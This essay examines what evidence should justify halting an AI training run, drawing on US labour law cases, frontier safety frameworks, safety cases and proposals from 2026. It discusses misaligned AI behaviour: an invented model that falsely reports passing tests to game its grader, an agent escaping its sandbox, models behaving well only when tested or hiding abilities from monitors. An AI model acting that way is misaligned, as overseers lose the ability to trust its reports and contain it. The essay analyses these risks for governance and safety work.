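Company policies often accept much weaker evidence than these laws. The accelerator laboratory SLAC is subject to the Energy Department rule, but its procedure gives employees the right to refuse tasks they "feel pose undue risk to themselves, co-workers, or the environment". An employee can feel that a risk is undue without being able to give a reason, and the risk need not involve death or serious injury. Hastings-Woodhouse gives the example of Toyota, where anyone on a production line may pull a cord to stop it if they suspect a threat to safety or vehicle quality.

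Employers can be this generous because they control the restart. If a worker stops the line over a harmless noise, a supervisor can restart it within minutes. Statutes limit an employer's power to punish, and legislators have reserved that protection for serious cases. So an AI company that adopts a "stop when in doubt" policy lets its staff stop work on little more than a hunch, but the law may not protect them if the company changes its mind.

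### What AI staff can rely on

Most of these laws fit AI work poorly. A reviewer who fears that a model is learning to deceive people is in no physical danger herself, and the people she worries about are mostly strangers. A separate Energy Department rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), protects contractor staff who refuse to take part in an activity because of a "reasonable fear of serious injury" to themselves, other employees or members of the public. That rule is the closest match for her concern, but it would cover a private AI company only for work as an Energy Department contractor.

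California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI that took effect in January 2026, applies a belief standard to disclosing a danger but gives employees no right to stop work. It protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they have "reasonable cause to believe" that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. They may report the danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company.

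No law written for AI appears to protect an employee who halts a training run over a safety concern. California's general labour law protects people who refuse to take part in breaking the law. This might help someone who refuses to work on a run that violates the developer's own published safety framework, since SB 53 penalises such violations. But that protection depends on whether the work is illegal, and a dangerous run may be legal.

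Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a way to fill this gap in a hypothetical AI project run by the US government. Any member of the technical staff who suspected extreme and imminent risk could halt a training run immediately. One designated person would carry out the instruction. That person would have no contact with the model while in the role, in case it had become able to manipulate people. The employee who called the halt might then have an hour to write a justification for the compliance and risk teams. If those teams found the threat credible, the matter would go to the project's board within several more hours. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior people.

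Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that someone could sabotage the project by misusing the power to halt it, and offers a weaker version in which staff may only request a pause. She prefers the full power if a loss of control could happen within hours or minutes, a possibility she calls speculative but not thoroughly rebutted. She notes that the right recognised in Whirlpool would let a contractor refuse only her own duties, so the project itself would have to create the power to halt all work.

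The blog Astral Codex Ten suggests that employees refuse together. Any two workers who organised over working conditions would have the same kind of legal protection as the Baltimore machinists, even without a formal union. Staff at two rival companies could each agree to strike if their own employer adopted a model design that is harder to monitor, so that neither company would fear falling behind the other. The post says this example may be only borderline legal.

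The proposal applies only to what counts as a working condition. Automating researchers' jobs would probably qualify. According to the post, a catastrophe that destroyed the world would probably not, because the law covers only harm that falls more heavily on the workplace than on everything else. The post argues that this limit hardly matters in practice, since good AI researchers are worth tens of millions of dollars each and companies would be reluctant to dismiss dozens of them. That may be true of star researchers, but it doesn't protect a contractor who reads transcripts. Bargaining power also has no connection with being right, so a group that is hard to replace could win an unjustified halt as easily as a justified one.

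### The reviewer and her 14 transcripts

In the invented case, the reviewer who found 14 false reports among 200,000 transcripts would meet this standard. She sincerely believes the run is dangerous, and a competent colleague could read the same transcripts and agree. She may therefore stop the run that evening and defend her decision on Monday. If the cause turns out to be a harmless fault in the grader, she is in the same position as James Brown, who reasonably believed the truck was unsafe although it seems to have been safe.

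She would almost certainly fail the American rule, since nobody faces death or serious injury that night, but her company could still use the rule's other conditions. It could ask whether she had a reasonable alternative, such as suspending only the tasks scored by the suspect grader, whether she had raised the problem with the people running the job, and whether there was time to inspect the grader's code before the next stage of training. Her case for stopping the whole run overnight is weak if her colleague could settle the question in an hour, but much stronger if he says, as Brown's supervisor did, that half the graders have problems and the work has to go on.

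### When competent people disagree

Critics of this view argue that a "reasonable belief" standard works only where competent people broadly agree about what is dangerous. Truck drivers agree that failed brakes kill people, but AI researchers may agree about every transcript and still disagree about whether further training would make a deceptive model more likely. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that people would likely dispute what counts as a reasonable belief about AI hazards.

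The objection is serious because a small change of wording can decide the outcome. The test under this view is whether a competent person *could* believe that the run is dangerous, while the test under the American rule is whether a reasonable person *would* conclude that the danger is real. Where experts are evenly divided, almost any sincere fear passes the "could" test, so it requires little more than honesty. The "would" test may have no answer, because some competent people would reach that conclusion and others would not. A manager who has to decide may simply apply her own view of the hazard.

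Ordinary practice could fill the gap, but it tends to favour the majority. Garrahan describes a worker who refused to operate a large machine with many blind spots unless someone helped him avoid hitting people. His employer pointed out that no other operator had such help. The complaint failed because investigators found that he had no reasonable fear of death or serious injury. Garrahan does not say how much the other operators' habits counted. But if common practice set the standard at an AI company, a lone employee who noticed a new hazard would lose because nobody else had noticed it.

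The judges in City Disposal took a better approach. They examined what Brown had seen, whether his words matched it, and how his supervisors had responded, without trying to settle whether truck 244 was safe. An AI company could judge its reviewer in the same way, by asking whether she can point to particular transcripts, has taken the faulty grader into account, and can name a test that might prove her wrong. Two experts who disagree about the hazard could often agree on those points.

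This makes the standard workable for deciding whether to protect her and whether to allow a short halt. It is much less useful for deciding how long the run should stay stopped. If the two colleagues still disagree after the tests, each may hold a reasonable belief, and the company needs some other rule to choose between them. Giving many employees the power to stop a run makes this harder, because the most worried of them can act alone.

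## The case for objective evidence

An employee who stops a training run also stops the work of many people who do not share her fear. Supporters of an objective standard think she should first give those people facts they can check, such as logs, measurements or test results.

Belief is also hard to check. A manager can reread a log but cannot verify that a colleague is sincere, and sincere people are often wrong. Someone who dislikes a project may honestly come to see it as dangerous. Requiring the belief to be reasonable helps little when experts disagree.

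A rule that stops work for every sincere worry may not last. Suppose 200 people can stop a run, and each has a one in a hundred chance of raising an honest false alarm in a given month. False alarms would then stop the run about twice a month. Managers would learn to override the alarms, or would take away people's power to stop the run, and a later alarm that was correct might not stop it.

Evidence also helps the person who is worried. Without it, colleagues tend to judge a concern by how much standing the person raising it has in the company. A log is just as persuasive when a junior or unpopular employee presents it.

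### False airflow records at the Gateway mine

American courts considered these arguments in a dispute over a Pennsylvania coal mine. According to the US Supreme Court's *Gateway Coal Co. v. Mine Workers* (1974), a worker noticed on 15 April 1971 that the airflow was unusually weak, which lets coal dust and flammable gas build up. His foreman measured 11,000 cubic feet per minute, less than half the normal rate but still above the legal minimum. The company evacuated the mine, found that a ventilation structure had collapsed, and repaired it.

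Two days later, inspectors came at the union's request. They found that the structure had apparently collapsed between 4 and 4:30 that morning, yet three foremen had recorded checks between 5 and 8 that showed no drop in airflow. The state inspector seized the record book and said he would press criminal charges. About 200 miners voted not to work unless the company suspended all three men, and it did.

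At the end of May a state agency told the company it could take the foremen back. One had retired, and when the other two were due to return on 1 June, the miners on all three shifts went on strike. The company offered to let an independent arbitrator decide, but the union refused. The two foremen later pleaded no contest to falsifying the records and paid fines of $200 each.

A trial judge ordered the miners back to work and sent the dispute to arbitration, but kept the foremen suspended until the arbitrator ruled. The appeals court sided with the miners because it thought they should not have to risk their lives on the judgement of an arbitrator whose own life was not at risk.

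The US Supreme Court reversed that decision by eight votes to one. The miners' contract required arbitration of disputes, and the Court took this to imply a promise not to strike over them. Section 502 of the Labor Management Relations Act makes an exception for workers who stop work in good faith because of "abnormally dangerous conditions". Justice Lewis Powell wrote that the union had to present "ascertainable, objective evidence" of such a condition to claim this exception, and that an honest belief was not enough.

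Powell feared that without a requirement for objective evidence, judges would have to speculate about workers' motives. Anyone who honestly worried that a colleague might one day make a dangerous mistake could demand the colleague's dismissal and walk out. Powell also argued that if strikes settled safety disputes, safety would depend on which side was economically stronger rather than on an impartial look at the facts.

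Justice William Douglas dissented. The government classed the mine as especially hazardous, and a year earlier its workers had complained that supervisors were not testing for gas. Powell had described the miners' fear as a "generalized doubt" about their supervisors, but Douglas pointed out that these supervisors had not contested the charge of falsifying safety records. He thought Congress wrote section 502 to recognise self-preservation, and that a 1969 mine safety law left arbitrators no role in such disputes.

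Douglas had a point, because the miners had objective evidence that proved the records were false. They could not prove that the two foremen would endanger anyone in future, and Powell doubted that the false records alone would be enough. But the Court did not have to settle this, since the trial judge had already removed the foremen from the mine while the arbitrator considered the case. The miners lost the right to strike, but they still had the protection they had struck for until the neutral arbitrator ruled. The arbitrator eventually let the two men return.

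The miners' contract also let a mine safety committee stop work on belief alone. If the committee believed that an area was immediately dangerous and recommended removing the workers, the company had to comply. Committee members who acted arbitrarily could lose their seats. The committee never used this power in the dispute, and Powell objected that the miners had bypassed the one procedure that discouraged unreasonable stops. An AI developer could do the same by giving a few named people the power to halt a run on belief alone and removing anyone who abused it.

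### Uranium dust at TNS

The standard is harder to apply when harm builds up slowly and nobody can see or feel it. TNS made armour-piercing ammunition in Jonesboro, Tennessee, from depleted uranium, a mildly radioactive metal whose dust can cause cancer and damage the kidneys. About 100 workers represented by a union stopped work on 1 May 1981, as their contract expired, and said the plant was unsafe. TNS hired permanent replacements and refused to take the original workers back.

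The National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces labour law, dismissed the workers' case in 1992, but its members could not agree on why. An appeals court told it to settle on a rule. The NLRB's *TNS, Inc. and Oil, Chemical and Atomic Workers International Union, AFL–CIO* (1999) set four conditions for slow-acting dangers:

- The workers believed in good faith that conditions were abnormally dangerous.
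- That belief contributed to the walkout.
- Ascertainable, objective evidence supported the belief.
- The danger posed an immediate threat to health or safety.

The Board read "immediate" loosely. When exposure is cumulative, there may never be one moment when workers obviously need to leave, so the Board accepted a present and reasonable possibility of serious future illness as sufficient. The workers did not have to prove that the plant was actually dangerous.

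The NLRB applied this test and ruled for the workers. Uranium dust had exceeded the permitted concentration at 11 workstations, and average radiation doses were higher than elsewhere in the US nuclear industry. The plant followed an Army standard for uranium in urine, which set one level for notice and a higher one for action. Between 1977 and 1981, 52% of employees had at least one sample above the notice level, and 19.5% had one above the action level.

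The Sixth Circuit's *TNS, Inc. v. N.L.R.B* (2002) overturned the ruling 21 years after the walkout. The judges accepted that the Board's test was a permissible reading of the law and that the workers were sincere, but found too little objective evidence to support the workers' belief. According to the full opinion, in FindLaw's *TNS, Inc. v. National Labor Relations Board*, the exposures were largely within limits that regulators had set with a considerable safety margin. State inspectors could have closed the plant but had not, and the judges said this "must count for something". They added that regulators can be slow or badly informed, so inaction does not prove that a workplace is safe. They also declined to make TNS pay for the Board's long delays.

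The Board and the court applied the same words to the same records and reached opposite results. An objective standard determines what kind of support a claim needs, but people can still disagree about how much is enough. The court's reading of the figures is also open to question, because it treated the urine results as within the Army standard although almost a fifth of the workers had exceeded that standard's action level at least once.

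The legal test survived, and it is less strict than its name suggests. The opinion on FindLaw cites an earlier case in which the Board accepted as "objective enough" an experienced driver's view that a truck was unsafe, because other drivers shared it. By that standard, an AI researcher's judgement might count as evidence if colleagues examined the same run and independently agreed with her.

### Limits fixed in advance

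The TNS case depended largely on limits that regulators had set before the dispute began. Capability thresholds could serve the same purpose for AI if the developer also decides in advance which test results would cross them and how it will respond. Nobody then has to judge a colleague's sincerity, and people can agree on the rule before they know whose project it will delay.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, describe a full version of this approach with two linked limits. One is for risk, measured for example by how well a model performs on hacking tests. The other is for safeguards, measured for example by how often users trick the model into giving forbidden help. If the model crosses the risk limit, the developer must show that its safeguards meet their limit, or stop development or release until they do.

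Published frameworks fall well short of this. Stelling and her co-authors at SaferAI scored the frameworks of 12 AI developers on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. On the commitment to stop work if safeguards prove inadequate, four developers shared the highest score, 50%, and most of the others scored 25% or less.

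| Developer | Commitment to stop | Weakness that Stelling and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "Halt further development" at critical thresholds | Does not cover withdrawing a model already in use |
| Anthropic (2025 version) | Pause training of more capable models; withdraw a model as a last resort | Weaker wording on release |
| Meta | Stop development if safeguards fail | Applies only if the model would "uniquely enable" a threat |
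| xAI | "May temporarily fully shut down" a system | Optional, and only for "material and unjustifiable" risks |

Few developers say what test result would trigger a stop. Stelling and colleagues gave eight of the 12 developers they assessed a score of 10% or less for numerical risk limits, and none scored above 10% for numerical thresholds for safeguards against misuse. A developer might promise to act if a model gives "meaningful uplift" to someone planning an attack, without defining how much help is meaningful. OpenAI has one of the few numerical triggers, which applies if AI speeds up AI research so much that a generation's worth of improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

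These scores measure written commitments against a deliberately demanding benchmark, so a developer may behave better or worse than its score suggests. But vague wording defeats the purpose of an objective standard. If nobody has defined "meaningful", two engineers can agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the model has crossed the threshold.

A developer can also remove a threshold. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, and that its Grok 4 model exceeded those for hacking. The final version, published in August 2025, no longer contained them.

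Anthropic's 50% figure applies to a policy it has since replaced. In the original 2023 version, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026, in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Strong evidence of danger therefore no longer commits Anthropic to a pause unless it also has such a lead. The company can still stop voluntarily, as it did with its six-week delay.

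Someone who had pushed for the change argues in the forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the old promise was never as firm as it seemed. Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy, and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. This weakens one argument for objective evidence. Companies may well repeal a rule that stops work over every sincere worry, but Anthropic also dropped a rule tied to measured capabilities within two and a half years.

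Thresholds are also limited to hazards that someone foresaw. All 12 developers scored 10% or less for their efforts to identify new kinds of risk. Of the seven halts in 2026, only OpenAI's August pause on Astra depended on a capability threshold.

### Who holds the evidence

There is a similar debate about AI law. Bommasani and colleagues (2025) argue in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* that governments should base policy on scientific understanding, not hype. They also want policy to generate evidence, for instance by encouraging tests before release, more disclosure by developers and legal protection for outside researchers.

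Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell had criticised earlier calls of this kind in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). They value evidence, but warn that too high a standard leads governments to neglect some risks, particularly those that are hard to measure or have no precedent. The tobacco and fossil fuel industries used demands for more evidence to delay regulation. AI developers also control much of the evidence about their own systems. Casper and his colleagues therefore argue that the first aim of regulation should be to help people find and study the risks.

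Both papers argue that governments should make evidence easier to obtain, so they agree more than their titles suggest. They differ mainly in emphasis. Bommasani and colleagues stress the harm that poorly informed rules can do, and Casper and his co-authors the harm that can occur while everyone waits for evidence.

The Gateway mine shows why it matters who controls the evidence. The foremen kept the airflow records, which were false. Miners learned this only because outside inspectors compared them with what had happened to the ventilation. An AI developer that demands objective evidence from a worried employee may likewise own every log she would need to provide it.

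The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large international group of experts, calls the wider problem an "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. Entrenchment is less of a danger for a developer, which can lift a two-day halt much more easily than a parliament can repeal a law.

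Defenders of an objective standard can accept much of this criticism. They can argue that a company that requires evidence should also have to keep complete records, let employees read them and run reasonable tests on request. A company that refuses should not benefit from the missing evidence. Employees would then have to provide only evidence they have a fair chance of getting.

### What the reviewer could show in a day

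The reviewer in the invented case is in much the same position as the Gateway miners. She can easily prove that the model's 14 reports are false, as the miners could with the airflow records, but proving that the falsehoods will lead to harm is much harder.

She could make three useful checks by the next evening. She could compare each report with the computer's own record of which programs ran, so that nobody has to rely on her reading of the transcripts. She could give the grader an invented report of passed tests and see whether it awards full marks, which would largely settle her colleague's claim that the grader is faulty. She could also check whether the false reports are becoming more common. Suppose the 200,000 attempts are spread evenly over the three weeks and 11 of the 14 false reports come from the last week. If the rate of false reports had stayed constant, the chance of at least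 that many falling in that week would be less than one in a thousand.

She could not show within a day that the model is learning to deceive people in general rather than to exploit one grader. She would need to test it on other tasks, and probably train it further with the grader repaired, to see whether the behavior disappears. She also could not show that continuing the run would harm anyone.

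The run would therefore continue under a strict rule that requires evidence of an actual danger. The Labor Board's version would give her a better chance, since it requires only objective support for a sincere belief. A rising rate of false reports, confirmed by the computer's records, might well be enough.

Under the Sixth Circuit's approach, the outcome would depend heavily on any limit the developer had set beforehand. A limit of one false report in 10,000 attempts would allow 20 in this run, so her 14 would not justify stopping it. A limit of one in 20,000 would allow only 10, and the run would stop that night. Whoever chose the limit would in effect have decided the dispute, perhaps months earlier and without having seen any of her transcripts. If nobody had set a limit, she and her colleague would agree on all 14 reports and still have no agreed way to decide whether that was too many.

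## The case for stopping until safety is shown

When a reviewer and her colleague cannot agree on whether an AI run is dangerous, a rule that requires evidence of danger lets the run continue. Supporters of stopping until safety is shown would halt it. They think that anyone who creates a risk to other people should show that the risk is acceptable, so doubt is a reason to stop.

Part of the argument for stopping is about fairness. A developer earns the revenue from a new model and decides how to build it, but much of the danger falls on strangers who never agreed to it. It seems wrong to make those strangers, or an employee worried about them, prove the danger first. The developer also has the model, the logs and the computers, so it can investigate much more easily than anyone else. If it may continue until somebody proves a hazard, it benefits from not looking, whereas having to show safety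 first gives it a reason to pay for the research.

Supporters of this view want the developer to name a level of risk and show that the work stays below it. They don't require certainty, and they can agree with Amodei that "we can never reduce risks to precisely zero".

### How a safety case works

Developers would usually meet this burden with a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the method to industries such as energy, petrochemicals and transport, where companies once showed safety by following set design rules. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and 1980s, critics argued that these rules did not push companies to examine the safety of the whole system. A safety case has to argue that the system is safe enough, so a list of passed tests doesn't count as one unless it comes with an explanation of why those tests are sufficient.

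The developer normally writes the safety case before a major decision. A reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and it then goes to the decision-makers, who assume the system is unsafe unless the argument convinces them otherwise.

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts and sketch one for an imaginary chatbot. The last column of the table below adds examples of findings that would defeat each part.

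| Part | In the sketch | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | One model, open to anyone with a free account, while an AI assistant flags misuse to staff | The developer connects the model to new tools that the case did not consider |
| Objective | Less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more | The objective leaves out another serious harm |
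| Argument | The model could not cause such an event even if it tried, because it stays below a set of capability limits | Someone finds a route to disaster that none of the limits covers |
| Evidence | Test results, expert advice on where the limits belong, reports from outside testers, and forecasts | A test was faulty, or the model did worse in it than it could have |

Engineers call a finding that undermines a safety case a defeater. In September 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its sandbox, which disproved an assumption in the company's safety case. OpenAI then had to repair the case or stop, without anyone having to show that the agent would do harm.

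A safety case can look stronger than it is when it needs many claims to be true at once. Suppose it depends on five independent claims and the developer is 95% sure of each. The chance that all five are true is 0.95^5, or about 77%. Adding safeguards can reduce the risk when any one of them would prevent the harm. If there are three independent safeguards and each has a 5% chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is 1 in 8,000. But the safeguards may not be independent, because a model capable of breaking out of its sandbox may also be good at hiding from the monitor.

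The sketch uses what Buhl and colleagues call an inability argument, which holds that the model cannot do the dangerous thing. This is probably the easiest kind of argument to support. Once a model can do the dangerous thing, the developer must instead argue that its safeguards hold or that the model will not use its abilities to cause a catastrophe. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to reliably assure the safety of such systems. The burden is therefore heaviest for models with dangerous abilities, where a good case is most needed.

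### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

OpenAI proposed safeguards for reinforcement learning on 29 September 2026, while its most capable models were still on hold. According to The Indian Express, the proposal has three parts, which could serve as layers in a safety case. Alignment training should make a model less likely to misbehave, containment should stop it from getting out if it misbehaves anyway, and monitoring should catch it if containment fails.

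The company recommends cleaning the training data and adjusting graders to penalise cheating. After a safety analysis, developers would use partly trained models to attack their own sandboxes, then fix any gaps they find. They would store transcripts where nobody can edit them. A live monitor would page the person on call and automatically pause a run before it leads to harm.

OpenAI did not claim that this proved safety. It described safety cases as "an aspirational north star we are building towards" and said they were hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. The guidelines also do not cover internal use or release. OpenAI already requires safety cases for research jobs that use agents, but a company can require them long before it knows how to make them rigorous. Until it does, approval means only that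 the reviewers found nothing wrong with the case, which is weaker than a demonstration of safety.

### When a developer cannot rule out a danger

AI companies already reverse the burden of proof on the narrow question of whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. Under a "cannot rule out" rule, the developer treats the model as if it had crossed the threshold unless tests show that it hasn't.

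Suppose experts put the chance that an AI model has crossed a danger threshold at 10%. A rule that required a positive finding would change nothing, while a rule that applied whenever a crossing could not be ruled out would probably impose stricter requirements. No test brings the chance down to zero, so someone still has to decide whether 5%, 1% or 0.1% counts as ruled out.

The best-known example is Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The company's policy at the time required a set of protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), once a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but said it could no longer clearly rule it out, as it had for every earlier model, and activated ASL-3 as a precaution. It ruled out that ability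 for Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released the same day, which kept the older protections.

Anthropic released Opus 4 with filters that block help with such weapons and with tighter security against theft of the model's weights. It accepted weak evidence as grounds for these safeguards, which were ready and which most users would hardly notice. Stopping would have been a much more drastic step, so the decision is a poor precedent for stopping when in doubt, though people sometimes cite it as one. If the same doubt had meant shelving the model, Anthropic's staff would have been under far more pressure to conclude that the tests ruled the danger out.

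The decision also left open whether the new safeguards were good enough. A "cannot rule out" rule determines which safeguards a model needs, but the developer must still judge whether the model has them. Under its framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model at its High threshold until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. At the Critical threshold, this requirement also applies during development, which is why the same doubt about Astra in August 2026 led to a partial pause. In both frameworks, doubt about capability stops work only where the safeguards are missing, so a developer that builds them early enough may never have to stop.

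### The proposals of 30 November 2026

On the same day, OpenAI and Amodei each proposed extending this approach to the whole industry. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argue for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) becomes "relative to people". According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), they want developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models pass an agreed capability threshold. That places the burden of proof on the developer. OpenAI says it paused in September at a "real competitive cost" without knowing whether its rivals were equally careful, and argues that shared standards are therefore necessary.

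OpenAI would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations, so lower is better. Passing the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) traces the idea to a 22 November essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wanted developers to agree in advance on what monitoring improvements each threshold would require.

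Pachocki concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. OpenAI has published its own figures, but Infocom reports that they come from the company's internal code and outsiders cannot verify them. OpenAI also hasn't said where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a developer that broke it. Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" and said the details would matter a lot. One missing detail is the evidence standard, since "adequate" could mean almost anything.

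Amodei wants a law where OpenAI suggests an agreement between companies. In June he had compared AI models to aircraft, which must pass inspection before anyone may use them, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook*. His November proposals also cover training and internal use. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) lists two powers to block work:

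- Authorities could block the release, training or internal use of a model that poses an unacceptable risk to society, following clear procedures.
- They could block a model that reaches a given level of capability without meeting the safety and security standards for that level.

These powers seem to place the burden of proof differently. To use the first, an authority would presumably have to find the risk unacceptable, while under the second it would be enough that the developer had failed to meet the standard. Neither power sets how much evidence is required. Amodei would leave the thresholds to a qualified agency and proposes no figures, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. The agency could therefore turn his principles into a very strict or very lax rule.

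His proposed waiting period would apply even without evidence of danger. A developer could not use a much more capable model to improve its successors for the first 60 to 90 days, except in safety work, and an agency could extend the period. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on its own models, partly to give its researchers time to study them.

Amodei applies the reversed burden at each threshold, where the company must show safety, but not to AI development as a whole. He believes that AI can be built safely and adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop", so the larger project continues unless someone persuades its leaders otherwise. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes this or how he would find out if he were wrong, and asks for a much better safety case.

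### Proving a negative

The oldest objection to this view is that nobody can prove that something will never happen. If a model makes *n* independent attempts at a task without a failure, one can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below roughly 3/*n*. Even if all 200,000 transcripts in the invented case had been free of failures, they would only have shown a rate below about one in 67,000, so a model that makes a million attempts a day could still fail about 15 times a day.

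It is much harder to show by testing that catastrophes are rare enough. A developer would need about 30 million years of operation without a disaster to confirm the objective in the chatbot sketch by observation alone. No one can test for that long, so a safety case for rare catastrophes has to depend on an argument about why they cannot easily happen.

Developers can answer part of this objection by making narrower claims. Engineers may be able to show that a particular run, in a particular sandbox with no stored passwords, cannot reach the internet this week, even though nobody can show that a model is safe in general. A narrow claim can also expire. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues allows for a year of expected improvement in the tools and prompts people use with the model, after which the developer must write a new case. However, many narrow claims together do not show that a model is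 safe, and someone has to identify the hazards that none of them covers.

Testing is also less informative if a model can tell that it is being tested. The 3-divided-by-*n* rule assumes that the model behaves the same way in the test as in use, and a model that behaves well only under observation could pass any number of tests. OpenAI's guidelines recommend tracking how often models recognise a test and setting levels of recognition that would block the work, but this helps only if the developer can detect when a model recognises a test.

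The problem is most serious for safety cases that depend on a model's good intentions. It is less serious for cases based on containment, because effective containment works whatever the model's intentions are. But these cases still require an estimate of the model's ability to escape, and a model could hide that ability too.

### Who writes and judges the case

The developer writes the safety case and wants it to show that the system is safe. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs, and the company's leaders, overseen by a board committee, may accept or reject its advice. Critics of safety cases in other industries say they give false assurance, because good cases are very hard to write and bad ones are hard to detect. Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence that the method works, though practitioners mostly think it does.

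Outside review is the obvious remedy, and a safety case makes it easier by putting the developer's assumptions in writing for reviewers to challenge. But thezvi asks who would audit such reports and decide whether they are good enough, and doubts that anyone could specify a report that a determined company could not game. He also reports that developers, to protect their trade secrets, have not given embedded evaluators (outside experts who work inside the company) the full employee-like access they promised.

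A reviewer may also approve a safety case that nobody understands. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, warn that this is becoming more likely as companies hurry and use AI to write their safety documents. A safety case used to show at least that the people who wrote it understood the system, but an AI-generated one can be coherent even if nobody has thought it through.

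One proposal is to assess the decision-maker's understanding. She would write a statement claiming that she understands enough to decide, and support it in four areas: the decision itself, how she has framed it, the system in its setting, and the argument that the system is safe. In each area she would have to show that she can explain the matter, reason about it, predict what would happen, challenge the argument and revise her view. She would also list what she does not understand and say whether it matters. A separate document would identify the simplifications in the safety argument and argue that they are true enough for the decision.

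A developer would have a practical reason to hold back if the executive responsible could not predict what the monitor would do when a model attacks it. She would not be ready to approve the run, whatever is written in the document. Barrett and colleagues applied the method to an invented robotics company that wants to use an AI coding agent which might secretly work against it. The analysis led them to change the system and its safety argument as well as the decision, but they played all the roles themselves. They also devised tests for decision-makers but did not try them on anyone, so it is unknown whether the tests can distinguish real understanding from a well-prepared answer.

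### A standard that nobody can meet

Critics argue that a rule requiring highly capable models to be shown safe amounts to a ban if nobody can yet show this. The tools for meeting such a rule are mostly missing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines an earlier OpenAI proposal, from June, and finds that most of the measurement methods, threshold definitions and assessing institutions it depends on do not exist yet.

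US Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Casar says openly that he wants to prohibit AI "too powerful for humans to control", and legislators can debate and vote on that. A safety requirement that no developer could ever satisfy would have the same effect without the debate, so anyone who proposes a safety requirement should say what evidence would satisfy it.

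The objection is weaker against modest requirements. OpenAI's September pause ended after about six days of repairs and tests, which shows that requiring evidence before work resumes doesn't have to stop it permanently. A developer that can't support a broad claim can also propose a more limited use, such as internal use by 20 people instead of release to millions. If it can't justify even that, supporters of this view would say that it should not run the model.

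### The reviewer's easier task

Under this view, the reviewer with the 14 false reports doesn't have to show that the model is dangerous. The developer should have written a safety case before the run began, which would probably have assumed that the grader rewards honest work. If her colleague is right that the grader is faulty, that assumption is false and the case fails. If he is wrong, the false reports have no known explanation, and the case doesn't account for them. Either way the run stops that night, even if the two of them still disagree about deception.

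Her colleague would then have to justify a restart. He couldn't show in a week that the model is not learning to deceive anyone, but he might be able to show that the false reports stop once the grader checks the computer's own records, and that the model can't reach anything outside its sandbox in the meantime. He would need further training to find this out, which a complete halt would prevent, so the company would have to let him train a small, closely watched copy while the main run is paused.

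## The case for short stops on weak evidence and long stops on strong evidence

Under the fourth view, longer and broader halts require stronger evidence. An honest worry about something specific is enough to stop one job for an hour, but stopping every job for months takes strong evidence that others can check. The three earlier views require the same evidence for stopping a run for an hour to inspect a grader as for cancelling it, although stopping it for an hour is a much smaller decision.

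A one-hour halt takes up about 0.2% of the time in a three-week run, so a developer can tolerate many false alarms. It also gives staff time to find out whether the hazard is real before the model changes any further. Even a slight chance of danger can therefore justify a short halt, but it is a poor reason for a six-month one, which is far more disruptive and gives the developer ample time to investigate. If months of competent testing find nothing, that is evidence against the hazard.

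Supporters also expect people to speak up earlier under this rule. An employee doesn't need proof to get an hour's pause, and a manager who thinks the employee is mistaken can more easily tolerate a pause that will soon end.

### Court orders in three steps

American courts can stop an activity before anyone has proved it unlawful. Federal courts do this in steps, each allowing a longer order than the last.

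| Order | What the applicant must show | Whom the judge hears | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary restraining order | Without notice to the other side, specific facts that clearly show immediate and irreparable injury | Sometimes only the applicant | Up to 14 days, and as long again for good cause; longer if the other side agrees |
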